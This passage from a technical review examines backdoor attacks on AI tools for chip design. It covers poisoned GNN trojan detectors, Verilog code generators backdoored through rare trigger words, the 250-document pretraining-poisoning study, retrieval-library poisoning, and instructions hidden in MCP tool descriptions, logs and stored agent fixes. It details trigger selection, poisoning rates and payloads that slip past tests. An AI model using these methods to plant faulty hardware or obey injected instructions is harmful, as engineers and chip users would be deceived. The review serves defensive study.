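degree centrality = number of links ÷ (number of nodes − 1)

The second step uses a surrogate, a network trained to imitate the target detector's outputs. The attacker removes each highly ranked node in turn, measures how much the surrogate's output changes, and places the pattern where the change is largest. The surrogate must be trained before the poisoned detector exists, so the attacker would presumably have to query an earlier version or a similar model.

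The added logic consists of multiplexers, which pass on one of several inputs depending on a control signal. If all the inputs carry the same signal, the control signal does not affect the output. Multiplexers are common in ordinary designs, and Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao argue that they look less suspicious than XOR chains. This is plausible, but they do not report testing whether a person or a tool can find either pattern. They also do not explain in detail how a chosen graphlet becomes a particular arrangement of multiplexers.

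The attack on GNN4TJ used the same three targets and the same numbers of test circuits, with results averaged over five runs. The attack success rate was between 98 and 100 per cent at every pattern size and poisoning rate tested, including a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, which is about one circuit in a set of 29. The result is impressive if it holds on larger datasets, but one circuit out of 29 can influence a network far more than one in a collection of thousands.

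GRAFT also reports a "backdoor accuracy" of about 30 per cent. This is not comparable with the accuracy of 57 to 78 per cent in PoisonedGNN, because Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao measured it on circuits that contain the model trigger, where low accuracy means that the attack works. They do not discuss how accurate the poisoned detector remains on ordinary circuits, so it is unclear whether the detector would pass a buyer's test.

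### Hiding a stolen design

Both teams also attacked *GNN4IP* (Yasaei, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a detector of design theft. It uses a GNN to convert each of two circuits into a list of numbers and reports piracy if the lists are similar enough. The attack aims to make the detector report no match when a thief adds the model trigger to a stolen circuit. The experiments used 2,701 pairs formed from 74 netlists, all disguised versions of three small benchmark circuits. Alrahis and colleagues reached an ASR of 100 per cent with a pattern of 20 per cent of the circuit's size and a poisoning rate of 20 per cent, and the detector still labelled every ordinary pair correctly. With a pattern of only 2 per cent, the ASR rose from 67 per cent at a poisoning rate of 10 per cent to 100 per cent at 60 per cent. GRAFT achieved close to 100 per cent with patterns of 10 to 20 per cent and poisoning rates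 of 5 to 15 per cent. The backdoored detector passes a buyer's accuracy test much more convincingly here than in trojan detection. However, versions of the same three circuits appear in both training and testing, so the experiments do not show whether the attack would work on an unfamiliar design.

### Removing the pattern by synthesis

Logic synthesis tools routinely delete logic that has no effect, and both model triggers are built from such logic. Alrahis and colleagues ran circuits with and without the inversion chain through a commercial synthesis tool for a 22-nanometre process and got identical netlists. The layouts of one memory circuit with and without the chain differed only in minor wiring details.

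They present this as an advantage for the attacker, since the trojan remains in the chip while the pattern that hid it disappears. But they also acknowledge that a company could defend itself by running the optimisation first and giving the detector the simplified circuit.

For GRAFT, Kazemi Abharian and Pudukotai Dinakarrao ran 100,000 inputs through the altered training circuits and found that their function had not changed, but they report no synthesis test. A multiplexer with identical inputs is easy to recognise as redundant, so an ordinary synthesis tool would probably delete it too. If so, the same defence would work against both attacks.

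Optimising first has drawbacks. The detector would have to work on netlists, where Yasaei and colleagues found only 84 per cent of infected designs, compared with 97 per cent in RTL code, and took nearly 14 seconds per design. Their synthesis tool also deleted some trojans, such as one that wastes power without changing any output, and they set it to keep all signals and cells defined in the code. A company that copied this setting might also keep the attacker's pattern. With normal settings, a deleted trojan is harmless as long as the company makes the chip from the optimised netlist.

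An attacker could respond with a pattern that survives optimisation. Alrahis and colleagues suggest adding conditional statements but leave this to future work.

### Other countermeasures

Alrahis and colleagues tested two more defences. In one, randomised smoothing, the detector examines 20 small random samples of a circuit and takes a majority vote. Most samples are meant to miss the model trigger, but they also missed the trojans, so every detector, backdoored or not, labelled every circuit as clean.

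The other defence was to retrain the backdoored detector on clean circuits. Retraining for as long as the original training reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 0 for AES and PIC but left it at 100 per cent for RS232. Retraining for a quarter as long had no effect on any of the three. Alrahis and colleagues point out that a company able to do the full retraining could have trained the detector itself.

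They did not test Neural Cleanse, the trigger-reconstruction method also discussed for hotspot detectors. They expect it to fail because the pattern's size varies from circuit to circuit, and an earlier study found it unreliable against another attack on GNNs. Checking for unusually large circuits would not help, since the buyer of a block doesn't know how large it should be.

Detectors that label individual gates instead of whole circuits may be more promising. One of these, *GNN4Gate*, found on average 87 per cent of trojan gates and correctly passed 99.7 per cent of the others. A gate's label depends mainly on its surroundings, so a pattern elsewhere in the circuit should not affect it. Alrahis and colleagues expect such detectors to resist their attack, though they did not test any. An attacker might defeat such a detector by placing the pattern right beside the trojan.

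### What the attacker has to control

The attacker in PoisonedGNN controls the whole training process, but the attack only changes circuits and labels. A supplier of training data could therefore also carry it out, as Alrahis and colleagues note. The supplier would be in a weaker position, because it has to choose the poisoned circuits without seeing the trained detector and can't try many settings and keep the best result, as a trainer can.

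A related attack does need control of the model. Alrahis and Sinanoglu (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Vulnerability Analysis*, present BadGNN, which combines an honestly trained detector with a second network that only looks for the inversion chain. The combined model reports a trojan only if the first network finds one and the second finds no chain. Its ASR was 80 to 87.5 per cent with patterns of 20 per cent and 100 per cent with patterns of 50 per cent, which Alrahis and Sinanoglu call "considerably large". With the large patterns, accuracy on ordinary circuits matched that of the honest detector. Someone inspecting the delivered model might notice the second network, whereas PoisonedGNN leaves the detector's structure unchanged.

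| Attack | Assumed attacker | What the attack requires | Poisoning rate for trojan detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedGNN | Outside trainer | Changes to training circuits and their labels | 15–25% |
| BadGNN | Outside trainer | Control of the finished model | 50%, second network only |
| GRAFT | Someone with access to the training circuits | Changes to training circuits, and answers from a similar detector | 5% or more |

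GRAFT comes closest to an attack by an outside contributor of data, but it is unclear from its description whether the attacker also changes the labels of the poisoned circuits. If the attack requires false labels, a company could look for them by having experts recheck contributed circuits, which would be feasible for a few dozen circuits but difficult for thousands.

Small datasets also make poisoning easier. If a company trained its detector on a public collection of about 30 circuits, a contributor would need to plant only one or two to reach the lowest poisoning rate in GRAFT.

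### How much the honest detectors can find

These attacks matter only if the detector would have found the trojan without the backdoor. Thorat and colleagues argue that GNN detectors trained on small designs do poorly on larger ones, and that many studies use only a few targets, such as AES, PIC and RS232. Their own dataset is broader but has only 51 designs.

Trust-Hub can also make detectors look better than they are, because many of its infected designs are versions of the same circuit. *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on simpler detectors that classify individual gates, using the F1 score, which combines the share of trojan gates found with the share of alarms that are correct. One detector scored 0.914 when gates from the same circuit appeared in both training and testing, but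 only 0.460 when the researchers kept all versions of the tested circuit out of training. Yasaei and colleagues did keep the tested circuit out, so their results avoid this error.

Newer trojans are a more serious problem for GNN4TJ. *TrojanGYM* (Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the original version could not reliably detect trojans written by language models, and that a rebuilt version raised the detection rate on the paper's hardest set from 0 to 60 per cent. An attacker who can write a trojan that the detector already misses does not need to backdoor the detector. The backdoor would be more useful against a better detector, or to someone who wants to hide many different trojans without testing each one.

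## Code generators that write faulty hardware when a chosen word appears

A backdoored trojan detector is useful only to an attacker who can also get a trojan into the design, whereas a backdoored code generator can give a faulty circuit to an honest engineer who asks for a working one. Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) describe *RTL-Breaker* as the first study of such backdoors in models that write hardware code. They released it in November 2024, and it appeared at the DATE design automation conference in 2025.

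### What the attacker controls

Researchers had already backdoored models that complete software code. The first attacks planted insecure snippets that ordinary code scanners could find. Later ones hid the snippets in comments, and then used a language model to disguise them. Mankali and colleagues argue that defences developed for software don't transfer to Verilog, because they rely on software keywords and look for software mistakes such as buffer overflows.

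In their scenario, a developer takes a general language model and fine-tunes it, meaning that the developer trains it further on a specialised dataset. The dataset consists of requests in English, each paired with Verilog code, and some of it comes from public repositories. The attacker can alter part of the data, for example by owning a GitHub repository or tampering with a company's own collection, but has no influence over the training itself. The attack has four steps:

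1. The attacker counts the words in a typical training corpus and picks a rare one as the model trigger.
2. The attacker writes an altered version of some circuit and pairs it with requests that contain the word.
3. A language model (GPT-3.5 in the experiment) rewords the requests and varies the code, for both the altered circuit and clean versions of it.
4. The developer fine-tunes the generator on the mixture.

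The clean versions in step 3 are necessary because if every memory in the data were faulty, the model would write faulty memories for everybody, and somebody would soon notice. With both versions present, the model learns to write faulty memories only when the word appears.

Step 2 may be difficult for an outside contributor, who controls the Verilog they upload to GitHub but not necessarily the English request that goes with it. The developers of RTLCoder, for instance, used a GPT model to create their pairs of instructions and code. In that case, the contributor could only put the trigger in the code, in a comment or a name, and hope that it carried over into the request. RTL-Breaker includes triggers of this kind but reports no test in which another model wrote the requests.

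### Choosing the word

A common trigger word would activate the backdoor in many unrelated requests, making discovery more likely. Mankali and colleagues therefore counted keywords in VeriGen's training corpus, listed the ten rarest, and singled out "robust" and "secure" as promising. Both words also suit the attacker because an engineer who asks for a secure memory is probably working on something worth attacking.

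However, the corpus is mostly Verilog code, which contains few English adjectives. Engineers may use "secure" and "robust" much more often when they describe what they want, so the count is weak evidence of how often the backdoor would activate by accident. Two of the other triggers in the experiments, "arithmetic" and "simple", are ordinary words in circuit descriptions.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* that attackers will tend to choose trigger words that don't describe a circuit's function. They divide a request into functional requirements, such as "8-bit" or "synchronous", and non-functional ones, such as "secure" or "clean code". A non-functional word makes a better trigger, they argue, because adding it doesn't change what the circuit is supposed to do. A functional trigger has to be rare enough not to be set off by accident, but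 then few victims will ever ask for it. They present this as a strong tendency and accept that an attacker could depart from it. Two of the five RTL-Breaker triggers are arguably exceptions, since one is a signal name and the other is a choice of clock edge.

### Five places for a trigger

Mankali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They started from the VeriGen data, kept only code that a synthesis tool could parse, and removed irrelevant comments. Poisoned examples made up 4 to 5 per cent of the training data. The researchers ran five case studies with ten designs each and described one example from each study.

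| Where the model trigger is | Model trigger | Circuit | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "arithmetic" | 4-bit adder | Gives correct sums, but more slowly |
| Comment in the code | "simple" and "secure" | Priority encoder | Gives a wrong output for one input pattern |
| Module name | "robust" | Round-robin arbiter | Always favours the same unit for one combination of requests |
| Signal name | "writefifo" | First-in, first-out buffer | Fails to store one particular data value |
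| Code pattern | "negedge", the falling edge of the clock | Memory | Returns a fixed wrong value at one address |

The places in the first column are mainly places in the training examples. In the comment case, for example, the poisoned code has a harmless-looking comment containing the two words. When a user's request later contains those words, the model writes code with a similar comment and the altered logic.

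The adder example shows that a payload can do harm even when the circuit gives correct results. Adding two binary numbers works like addition on paper, with carries passing from one column to the next. In a ripple-carry adder, each column waits for the carry from the column before it. In a carry look-ahead adder, extra gates work out early which columns will produce a carry and which will pass one on, so the later columns don't have to wait. Both give the same sum, but the ripple-carry adder is slower. The difference is small for 4 bits but grows with the width of the numbers.

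The slower adder has no trigger in its circuit for a trojan detector to find, and it would pass an equivalence check because its outputs are correct. A timing analyser might reveal the delay if the adder lay on the chip's slowest path, but an engineer would probably attribute the delay to mediocre code.

It is also hard to prove that the backdoor caused the slow adder. That adder is a ripple-carry adder, the simplest kind, which an unpoisoned generator could easily write. Mankali and colleagues show one fast adder and one slow one, but don't count how often each appears with and without the trigger word, "arithmetic". Their two requests also differ in more than that word.

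The altered memory is a clearer case, because a generator without a backdoor would not write it. The memory has 256 addresses and returns the stored value at every address except the last, where it returns a fixed number. The paper also describes a version with "secure" as the trigger and reports that the backdoored model produced the extra logic "systematically and reliably".

The arbiter's payload is more subtle. A round-robin arbiter lets several units take turns using a shared resource, such as a memory. The altered arbiter always gives access to the same unit when a certain three of the four units request it at once. That unit is one of the three, so each decision looks valid by itself. To find the fault, a test would have to follow the order of turns over several clock cycles.

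### How well the faulty circuits hide from tests

Careful testing would catch most of these payloads. If a simulation reads the altered memory at random addresses, each read has a 1 in 256 chance of hitting the bad one, so 1,000 reads would miss it only about 2 per cent of the time. A test that writes to every address and reads it back would find the fault every time. The buffer loses one of 256 possible data values, so testing would catch its fault about as easily.

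The survey *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) says the modifications can evade standard functional checks because their syntax remains valid. This explanation is weak because functional tests check outputs, not syntax. The slow adder passes because its outputs are correct, while the altered memory passes only if the test skips the bad address.

Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that the usual checks later in the design flow could catch their payloads. To evade those checks, an attacker would need to tie the fault to a much rarer condition, and could use a known hardware trojan to do so. They left such trojans out because a backdoor works the same way whatever its payload, and they call re-implementing known trojans "arguably trivial". That may be right for the attacker who writes the poisoned examples, but it is less obvious that a model can learn a long and intricate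 payload as easily as a two-line one and adapt it correctly to a new design.

### What the benchmark could have noticed

The backdoored model's pass@1 on the benchmark VerilogEval was 0.97 times that of the clean model in the module-name case and 0.95 times in the signal-name case. Mankali and colleagues conclude that VerilogEval could not detect the malicious payload.

The conclusion is true, but the benchmark was unlikely to trigger the backdoor. VerilogEval has 156 tasks taken from the teaching website HDLBits, and checks each answer by simulating it on a fixed set of inputs (*VeriInteresting*, 2026). *VerilogEval* (2023), which introduced the benchmark, says each problem comes with a module header that fixes the names of the module and its inputs and outputs. A module name containing "robust" or an input called "writefifo" would therefore appear only if the people who wrote the exercises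 had happened to choose it. Mankali and colleagues themselves list the lack of rare words as a blind spot of the benchmark.

The backdoor therefore probably stayed inactive throughout the test. If so, the two figures show that poisoning did little damage to the model's ordinary work, but they are not evidence that a faulty arbiter or buffer would pass the benchmark's simulations.

Even the small declines may be noise. The paper gives only ratios, but if the clean model solved 40 per cent of the tasks, a drop of 3 to 5 per cent would be two or three tasks. Training the same model twice on the same data could produce a difference of that size.

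The benchmark also covers a limited range of designs. *Veri-Sure* (2026) finds that design patterns common in industry are sparse or absent in the second version of VerilogEval, and adds 53 tasks to fill the gaps. A backdoor aimed at one industrial type of circuit could go unnoticed even if its trigger word appeared in an exercise about a different circuit.

More importantly, RTL-Breaker reports no attack success rate (ASR). It gives examples of successful attacks, but readers can't tell whether the backdoor works in 50 per cent of attempts or 99 per cent.

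### A test with the trigger in every request

Yang and colleagues provide the missing figure for a variant of the attack, which they built to test a defence (covered in a later section) but also measured without one. They fine-tuned three code models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 12,000 pairs of requests and Verilog code, and poisoned 5 per cent of the pairs, or about 600. The trigger was the word "security", placed before "Verilog module" in the request.

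They then added the word to every task in two benchmarks: VerilogEval v2 and ResBench, whose 56 problems are more realistic.

| Model | ASR, VerilogEval | ASR, ResBench | Pass@1 on VerilogEval, clean model | Pass@1 on VerilogEval, backdoored model with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 89% | 93% | 35% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 82% | 89% | 42% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 94% | 98% | 42% | 46% |

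Here the backdoor was active in most of the answers, but pass@1 did not fall by much. This is stronger evidence than the ratios in RTL-Breaker that an ordinary benchmark can miss a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues' payload is best seen as a harmless stand-in for a trojan. It adds a signal that copies one of the module's inputs, and an instruction that stops the synthesis tool from deleting the copy. The copy connects to nothing else, so no output changes and every test passes. They describe it as a hidden register that captures data and could leak it through a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption. But the code describes a wire that follows the input and stores nothing. An attacker might still learn something by measuring the chip very precisely, but Yang and colleagues do not demonstrate a leak.

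The payload is nearly the same in every poisoned example, so it is easy for the model to learn. It is also easy to count, because the program that calculates the attack success rate (ASR) looks for this known pattern. A payload that had to differ for an adder, a buffer and a memory might succeed less often.

Yang and colleagues compared the word "security" with two cruder triggers from research on ordinary language models: the meaningless token "cf", inserted three times, and the sentence "Make sure the code is correct." On VerilogEval, both succeeded in 88 to 94 per cent of cases, about as often as "security", so an attacker seems to lose little reliability by choosing a natural word.

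Natural words may be less precise triggers, though. When another model reworded the requests, it sometimes replaced "security" with "secure" or "safe". The backdoor in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still succeeded in 61 per cent of the reworded ResBench tasks, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model's sensitivity to related words. This helps an attacker whose victim doesn't use the exact word, but it also increases accidental activations.

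Larger models were easier to backdoor. The average success rate for the three triggers rose from 79 per cent in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to 94 per cent in the 14-billion-parameter version. None of these experiments included any of the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### The cost of deleting comments

A developer might delete all comments before training to remove any triggers hidden in them. Mankali and colleagues tried this and found that pass@1 fell by a factor of 1.62. A model that had solved 40 per cent of tasks on the first attempt would now solve about 25 per cent. This is probably because comments help a generator learn how English descriptions correspond to code.

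The figure measures only the loss from deleting the comments. Mankali and colleagues do not report whether the deletion stopped the attack. It would not affect a trigger in the request, in a module name or in the code itself, so a developer who accepted the loss would still be exposed to four of the five kinds of trigger. Mankali and colleagues call instead for tools that can find and remove only the suspicious comments.

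### How much poison the experiments used

Whether an outsider could carry out the attack depends on how many poisoned examples it takes. The poisoning rate of 4 to 5 per cent in RTL-Breaker leaves this unclear. Mankali and colleagues give the example of 95 clean memory designs alongside 4 or 5 poisoned ones. If the rate applies only to designs of the targeted type, an attacker might need just a handful of files. If it applies to the whole dataset, the attacker needs far more. Five per cent of VeriGen's roughly 400 megabytes would be about 20 megabytes of Verilog, a conspicuous amount for one contributor.

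Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the same three triggers. The average ASR was about 46 per cent at 1 per cent poisoning, 92 per cent at the default 5 per cent, and 97 per cent at 10 per cent. A backdoor that works about half the time may be enough for some attackers, since engineers often ask a generator for several versions of the same circuit.

In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues (2026) used trojans that vary more from design to design. They fine-tuned two models on 1,000 examples, some clean and some containing trojans. The success rates were 94 and 96 per cent, but they do not state how many examples were poisoned. Both the training and the test trojans came from five types of circuit, so the result does not show whether the models would insert trojans into unfamiliar designs.

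In *RTLGuard*, Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali (2026) fine-tuned four models on 10,000 examples, 8,000 of which contained trojans, to test a method for repairing backdoored models. A language model had written these trojans into 5,000 clean designs, with instructions to preserve each circuit's normal function. The trojans changed outputs, leaked information, shut the circuit down or slowed it.

| Experiment | Training examples | Poisoned examples | ASR |
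|---|---|---|---|
| RTL-Breaker | Total not stated | 4–5% | Not reported |
| Yang and colleagues | 12,000 | About 120 (1%) | 46% |
| Yang and colleagues | 12,000 | About 600 (5%) | 92% |
| Yang and colleagues | 12,000 | About 1,200 (10%) | 97% |
| SafeTune | 1,000 | Not stated | 94–96% |
| RTLGuard | 10,000 | 8,000 (80%) | 68–94% |

The success rates are not directly comparable because Yang and colleagues searched for one known pattern, while the RTLGuard team used a language model to judge whether the code contained a trojan.

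The heavy poisoning in RTLGuard also reduced pass@1 on VerilogEval, from 32 to 19 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 57 to 29 per cent for CodeV-R1, a model specialised in Verilog. A buyer who ran a standard benchmark on such a model would see that something was wrong.

The poisoned models in RTLGuard may not have a backdoor in the usual sense. The paper names no trigger word and does not report how often the models write trojans in response to ordinary requests. Because four out of five training examples contained trojans, a model might learn to add them to everything. RTLGuard is therefore a useful test of repair, but it gives little evidence of how few poisoned examples an attack needs.

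### The 250-document study

All these experiments describe poison mainly as a share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that this may be the wrong measure. The study, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share.

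The main experiment tested poisoning during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so larger models received more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the text and repeated each run three times. Extra runs with smaller and larger amounts of text brought the total to 72 models.

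Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger, an invented tag, and then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. This was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the tag. To measure success, Souly and colleagues gave the models 300 passages with and without the tag and compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 indicated clear degradation in the text.

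The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The same number of documents was enough for both, even though the largest model had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

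The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to how developers make Verilog generators. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a question contained the trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for an ASR above 80 per cent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those poisoned examples made up 5 to 9 per cent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 per cent of the largest. They found a similar pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger.

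The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on how the developer trains the model. With a dataset of 1,000 examples, the number needed for an 80 per cent success rate rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model.

### What this means for Verilog generators

A low poisoning rate offers little reassurance, and this is the lesson most likely to apply in other settings. Yang and colleagues' sweep can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned examples, because the dataset always had 12,000 pairs, so both rose together. If the number matters rather than the rate, their 600 poisoned pairs would work about as well among 120,000, where they would make up only 0.5 per cent. A developer who collected ten times as much public Verilog would then gain little protection, and would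 give attackers more places to contribute poisoned code.

The figure of 250 documents does not carry over to Verilog generators. It comes from poisoning pretraining data so that a model writes gibberish when it sees a trigger that never occurs in normal text. Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, whereas a backdoored Verilog generator has to produce code that compiles, does what the engineer asked and includes a fault that fits the design. Anthropic, which ran the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more complex behaviours such as backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also cautions that the study does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex behaviour in a leading model.

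The Verilog results hint that the harder task may need more poisoned examples. With 120 poisoned pairs and three passes through the data, Yang and colleagues reached an ASR of only 46 per cent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80 per cent after one pass with 50 to 90 examples. But the models and training settings also differed, so the harder task may not explain the gap.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) provides more direct evidence about complex behaviour. It tested backdoors in models that act as agents, poisoning their pretraining text and then training them through several further stages. When 0.1 per cent of the text was poisoned, the trigger worked on about 20 per cent of prompts after the final stage, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At rates of 0.01 and 0.0005 per cent, it worked on at most 1.4 per cent. The researchers trained only one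 model at each of these rates, but the results suggest that small amounts of poison are less effective when the behaviour is more demanding and the model undergoes more training.

Later training is a second obstacle for the attacker. In one of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, training on 100,000 clean examples after all the poisoned ones reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. In another, 50 to 100 examples of the opposite behaviour (answering German questions in English) greatly weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. A company that fine-tunes a public model on its own trusted Verilog might also weaken a backdoor, but it would not know which behaviour to train against, and few companies have 100,000 clean examples.

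An attacker who poisons the Verilog fine-tuning data avoids much of this problem, because this fine-tuning is often the last stage of training. The datasets are also small. RTLCoder's had 27,000 pairs, so 250 poisoned pairs would make up almost 1 per cent of it, close to the lowest rate that Yang and colleagues tested.

Anthropic notes that attackers usually find it harder to get their material into a training set than to produce enough of it. For Verilog, the developer's choice of sources and filters may therefore matter more than the exact number of poisoned files an attack needs. To find that number, researchers would have to keep the poisoned designs fixed, vary the amount of clean Verilog, and use trojans that differ between circuits. None of the Verilog experiments described here did this.

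## Corrupted reference libraries, scripts and rule files in agent-run design

Many hardware code generators look up existing designs and add them to the model's prompt as examples, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who gets a bad example into the collection of designs can make the generator write faulty hardware code, even if nobody has tampered with the model's training. This attack is called retrieval poisoning. Design agents give attackers more openings because they also read tool descriptions, manuals, logs, saved scripts and rule files.

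### How DeepV looks up examples

Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues (2025), in *DeepV*, describe a Verilog generator that works this way. Its library holds 20,392 modules from GitHub, the open-source hardware site OpenCores and academic material. Most have fewer than 100 lines. The system works in five steps:

1. Software checks that each module compiles and that a synthesis tool accepts it.
2. It combines the code with the module's name, an English description, a list of ports and the original comments. It then converts this text into 384 numbers that represent its meaning.
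3. When an engineer makes a request, the system converts that into numbers too and finds the ten closest modules.
4. It drops modules with a low relevance score, and stops adding more where the score falls sharply from one module to the next. At most five remain.
5. It puts these modules into the prompt ahead of the request, and a language model writes the new code.

With DeepV, GPT-5's pass@1 on VerilogEval rose from 60.9 to 76.9 per cent. Part of the gain may come from better instructions, because the comparison run had a less carefully written prompt as well as no retrieval. In three of four larger designs, retrieving several modules gave no more correct results than retrieving one.

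This also means a single bad module could be enough for an attack. The entry checks would not keep it out, because a circuit with a trojan can compile and pass synthesis. The uploader also writes the module's comments and names, which help determine which requests retrieve it.

*VeriRAG* also uses retrieval, both to write Verilog and to write assertions. If one corrupted entry influenced both, the assertions might miss the fault in the design.

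### From a library entry to a chip

Suppose somebody uploads a working serial transmitter with an extra counter that silences the transmitter after a very large number of messages, and the module enters the library. When an engineer later asks for a serial transmitter, the system puts the module into the prompt. The model might leave the counter out, but if it copies the counter, the new RTL code has a trojan.

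Like the counter-based trojans described earlier, this one would pass a short simulation, and equivalence checking would miss it because the RTL code already contains it. The best chance of catching it is therefore before synthesis. An engineer might notice the counter when reading the code, or see in a coverage report that the statement silencing the transmitter never ran. A cruder fault, such as a wrong output for a common input, would probably show up in the first simulation.

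### CodePoisonRAG, an experiment on software

No one seems to have published an experiment that poisons the reference library of a Verilog generator. The review *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025) names two main security threats, accidental flaws and backdoors from poisoned training data. It also describes tools that look up security advice while writing Verilog, and these would depend on the advice being genuine.

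The closest evidence comes from software. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, September 2026) tested an attacker who contributes code to a public source but cannot see the victim's library, search method or model. The attacker guesses what programmers will ask for and, for each task, takes a sound function, removes a safeguard and adds a comment falsely claiming that the code is safe. One altered function, which lets users download log files, no longer restricts downloads to the log folder.

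The researchers added 85 such functions in Java and C, only one for each task, to a library of 12,053 sound ones. The poisoned functions made up 0.7 per cent of the library. They then gave three open models 85 requests, each matching one poisoned function, and had another language model judge whether the answers contained the intended flaw. They repeated the test with CodeGuarder, a defence that adds security advice to the prompt.

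| Model | ASR | ASR with CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 80% | 40% |
| Code Llama 13B | 93% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 80% | 60% |

Without CodeGuarder, the search put the poisoned function into the prompt for all 85 requests. Code Llama wrote the intended flaw 79 times, compared with 25 times when the library contained only sound code. The attack still succeeded 77 times without the false comments and 78 times with reworded requests.

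The attack had much less effect on tasks that the attacker had not anticipated. In 50 such tasks, a poisoned function reached the prompt 8 times and led to flawed code 6 times.

The exact percentages are uncertain. A second model judging the same Qwen answers found the flaw in 100 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent. The perfect retrieval is also a best case, because each request described what one of the poisoned functions did, and a real attacker would sometimes guess wrong about what users would request.

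### How far the result carries over to hardware

CodePoisonRAG applies to chip design by analogy. Models' tendency to imitate the examples they retrieve is the finding most likely to carry over. Qwen's answers had a similarity of 0.59 to the poisoned functions and 0.17 to the sound originals, on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepV's gains suggest that models writing Verilog also rely heavily on retrieved examples.

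It is less clear whether a model would copy a hardware trojan. The software attack mostly removes safeguards, which models often omit anyway, as the 25 flawed answers from the uncorrupted library show. A trojan adds logic that nobody asked for, and a capable model might leave it out or point it out to the engineer. A closer hardware equivalent to the software attack would be an encryption circuit that fails to erase its key after use.

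The three models in the experiment are also small, and the researchers switched off their built-in reasoning. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems based on Anthropic's Claude models resisted markedly better than others. The best models of late 2026 might therefore resist better than these three, though nobody has shown this for Verilog.

An attacker could tamper with the search instead of the library. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) treats the retriever, the component that selects the examples, as a second target and argues that poisoning a library directly often lacks stealth. CodePoisonRAG weakens that argument, since its attack needed only one poisoned entry per task.

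### Tool descriptions, logs and saved scripts

Agents take in much more than example circuits. *AutoEDA* (2025) presents an agent that writes scripts in Tcl, the usual language for controlling EDA tools. The agent runs them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced for connecting models to tools. An MCP server gives the agent a list of tools with an English description of each.

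According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a malicious server can hide instructions in its tool descriptions. The agent loads these descriptions before the user types anything, and the hidden instructions can override the agent's legitimate ones. The survey gives the example of a compromised email server that secretly copied outgoing messages to an attacker. The server altered the emails itself, so the incident shows that malicious tools get into use, but not that a description misled a model. In a chip company, a similar tool could leak confidential designs.

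A tool's output can also carry hostile text, and *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) points out that this output may go back into the model's prompt. EDA tool logs often repeat names and messages from the design files, so text planted in a purchased circuit block could reach the agent when it reads the log.

Reusable instructions, often called skills, pose a similar risk. *SoK* (2026), a survey of skills, warns that a compromised skill can misdirect an agent even if the skill's title and summary look harmless.

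A bad instruction may also remain in use after the task that introduced it. Zang and colleagues describe agents that look up old error logs and documentation when a script fails. *Self-Evolving Beyond Human-Crafted Experience for EDA Scripting* (2026) describes an agent that stores experience from past tasks for later use. If an attacker planted a false fix in such a store, the agent could apply it to many designs.

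For example, the fix might set the timing analyser to ignore a slow path. The design would then pass the timing check because the script had excluded that path. Rerunning the analyser with the team's own settings would expose the problem.

### Design-rule files

If somebody loosened a rule in the factory's geometric rule file, the rule checker could pass a layout that the factory cannot print reliably. Basu and colleagues used a similar attack, a falsified gate library, to make a timing analyser give wrong results.

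Language models now help to write such checkers. *DRC-Coder* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2024) uses one agent to interpret the factory's text and drawings and another to write the code. The aim is speed, since a simplified checker can examine a small cell in 0.05 seconds, while a commercial tool takes 215. The agents revise their code until its results match the commercial tool's. On 207 layouts, the finished checkers matched it perfectly.

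This comparison would protect against a false description of a rule, because the new checker's results would differ from the commercial tool's. But if the commercial tool's rule file were corrupt, the agents would keep revising a correct checker until it produced the same error. An error could also go unnoticed if none of the 207 layouts tested it.

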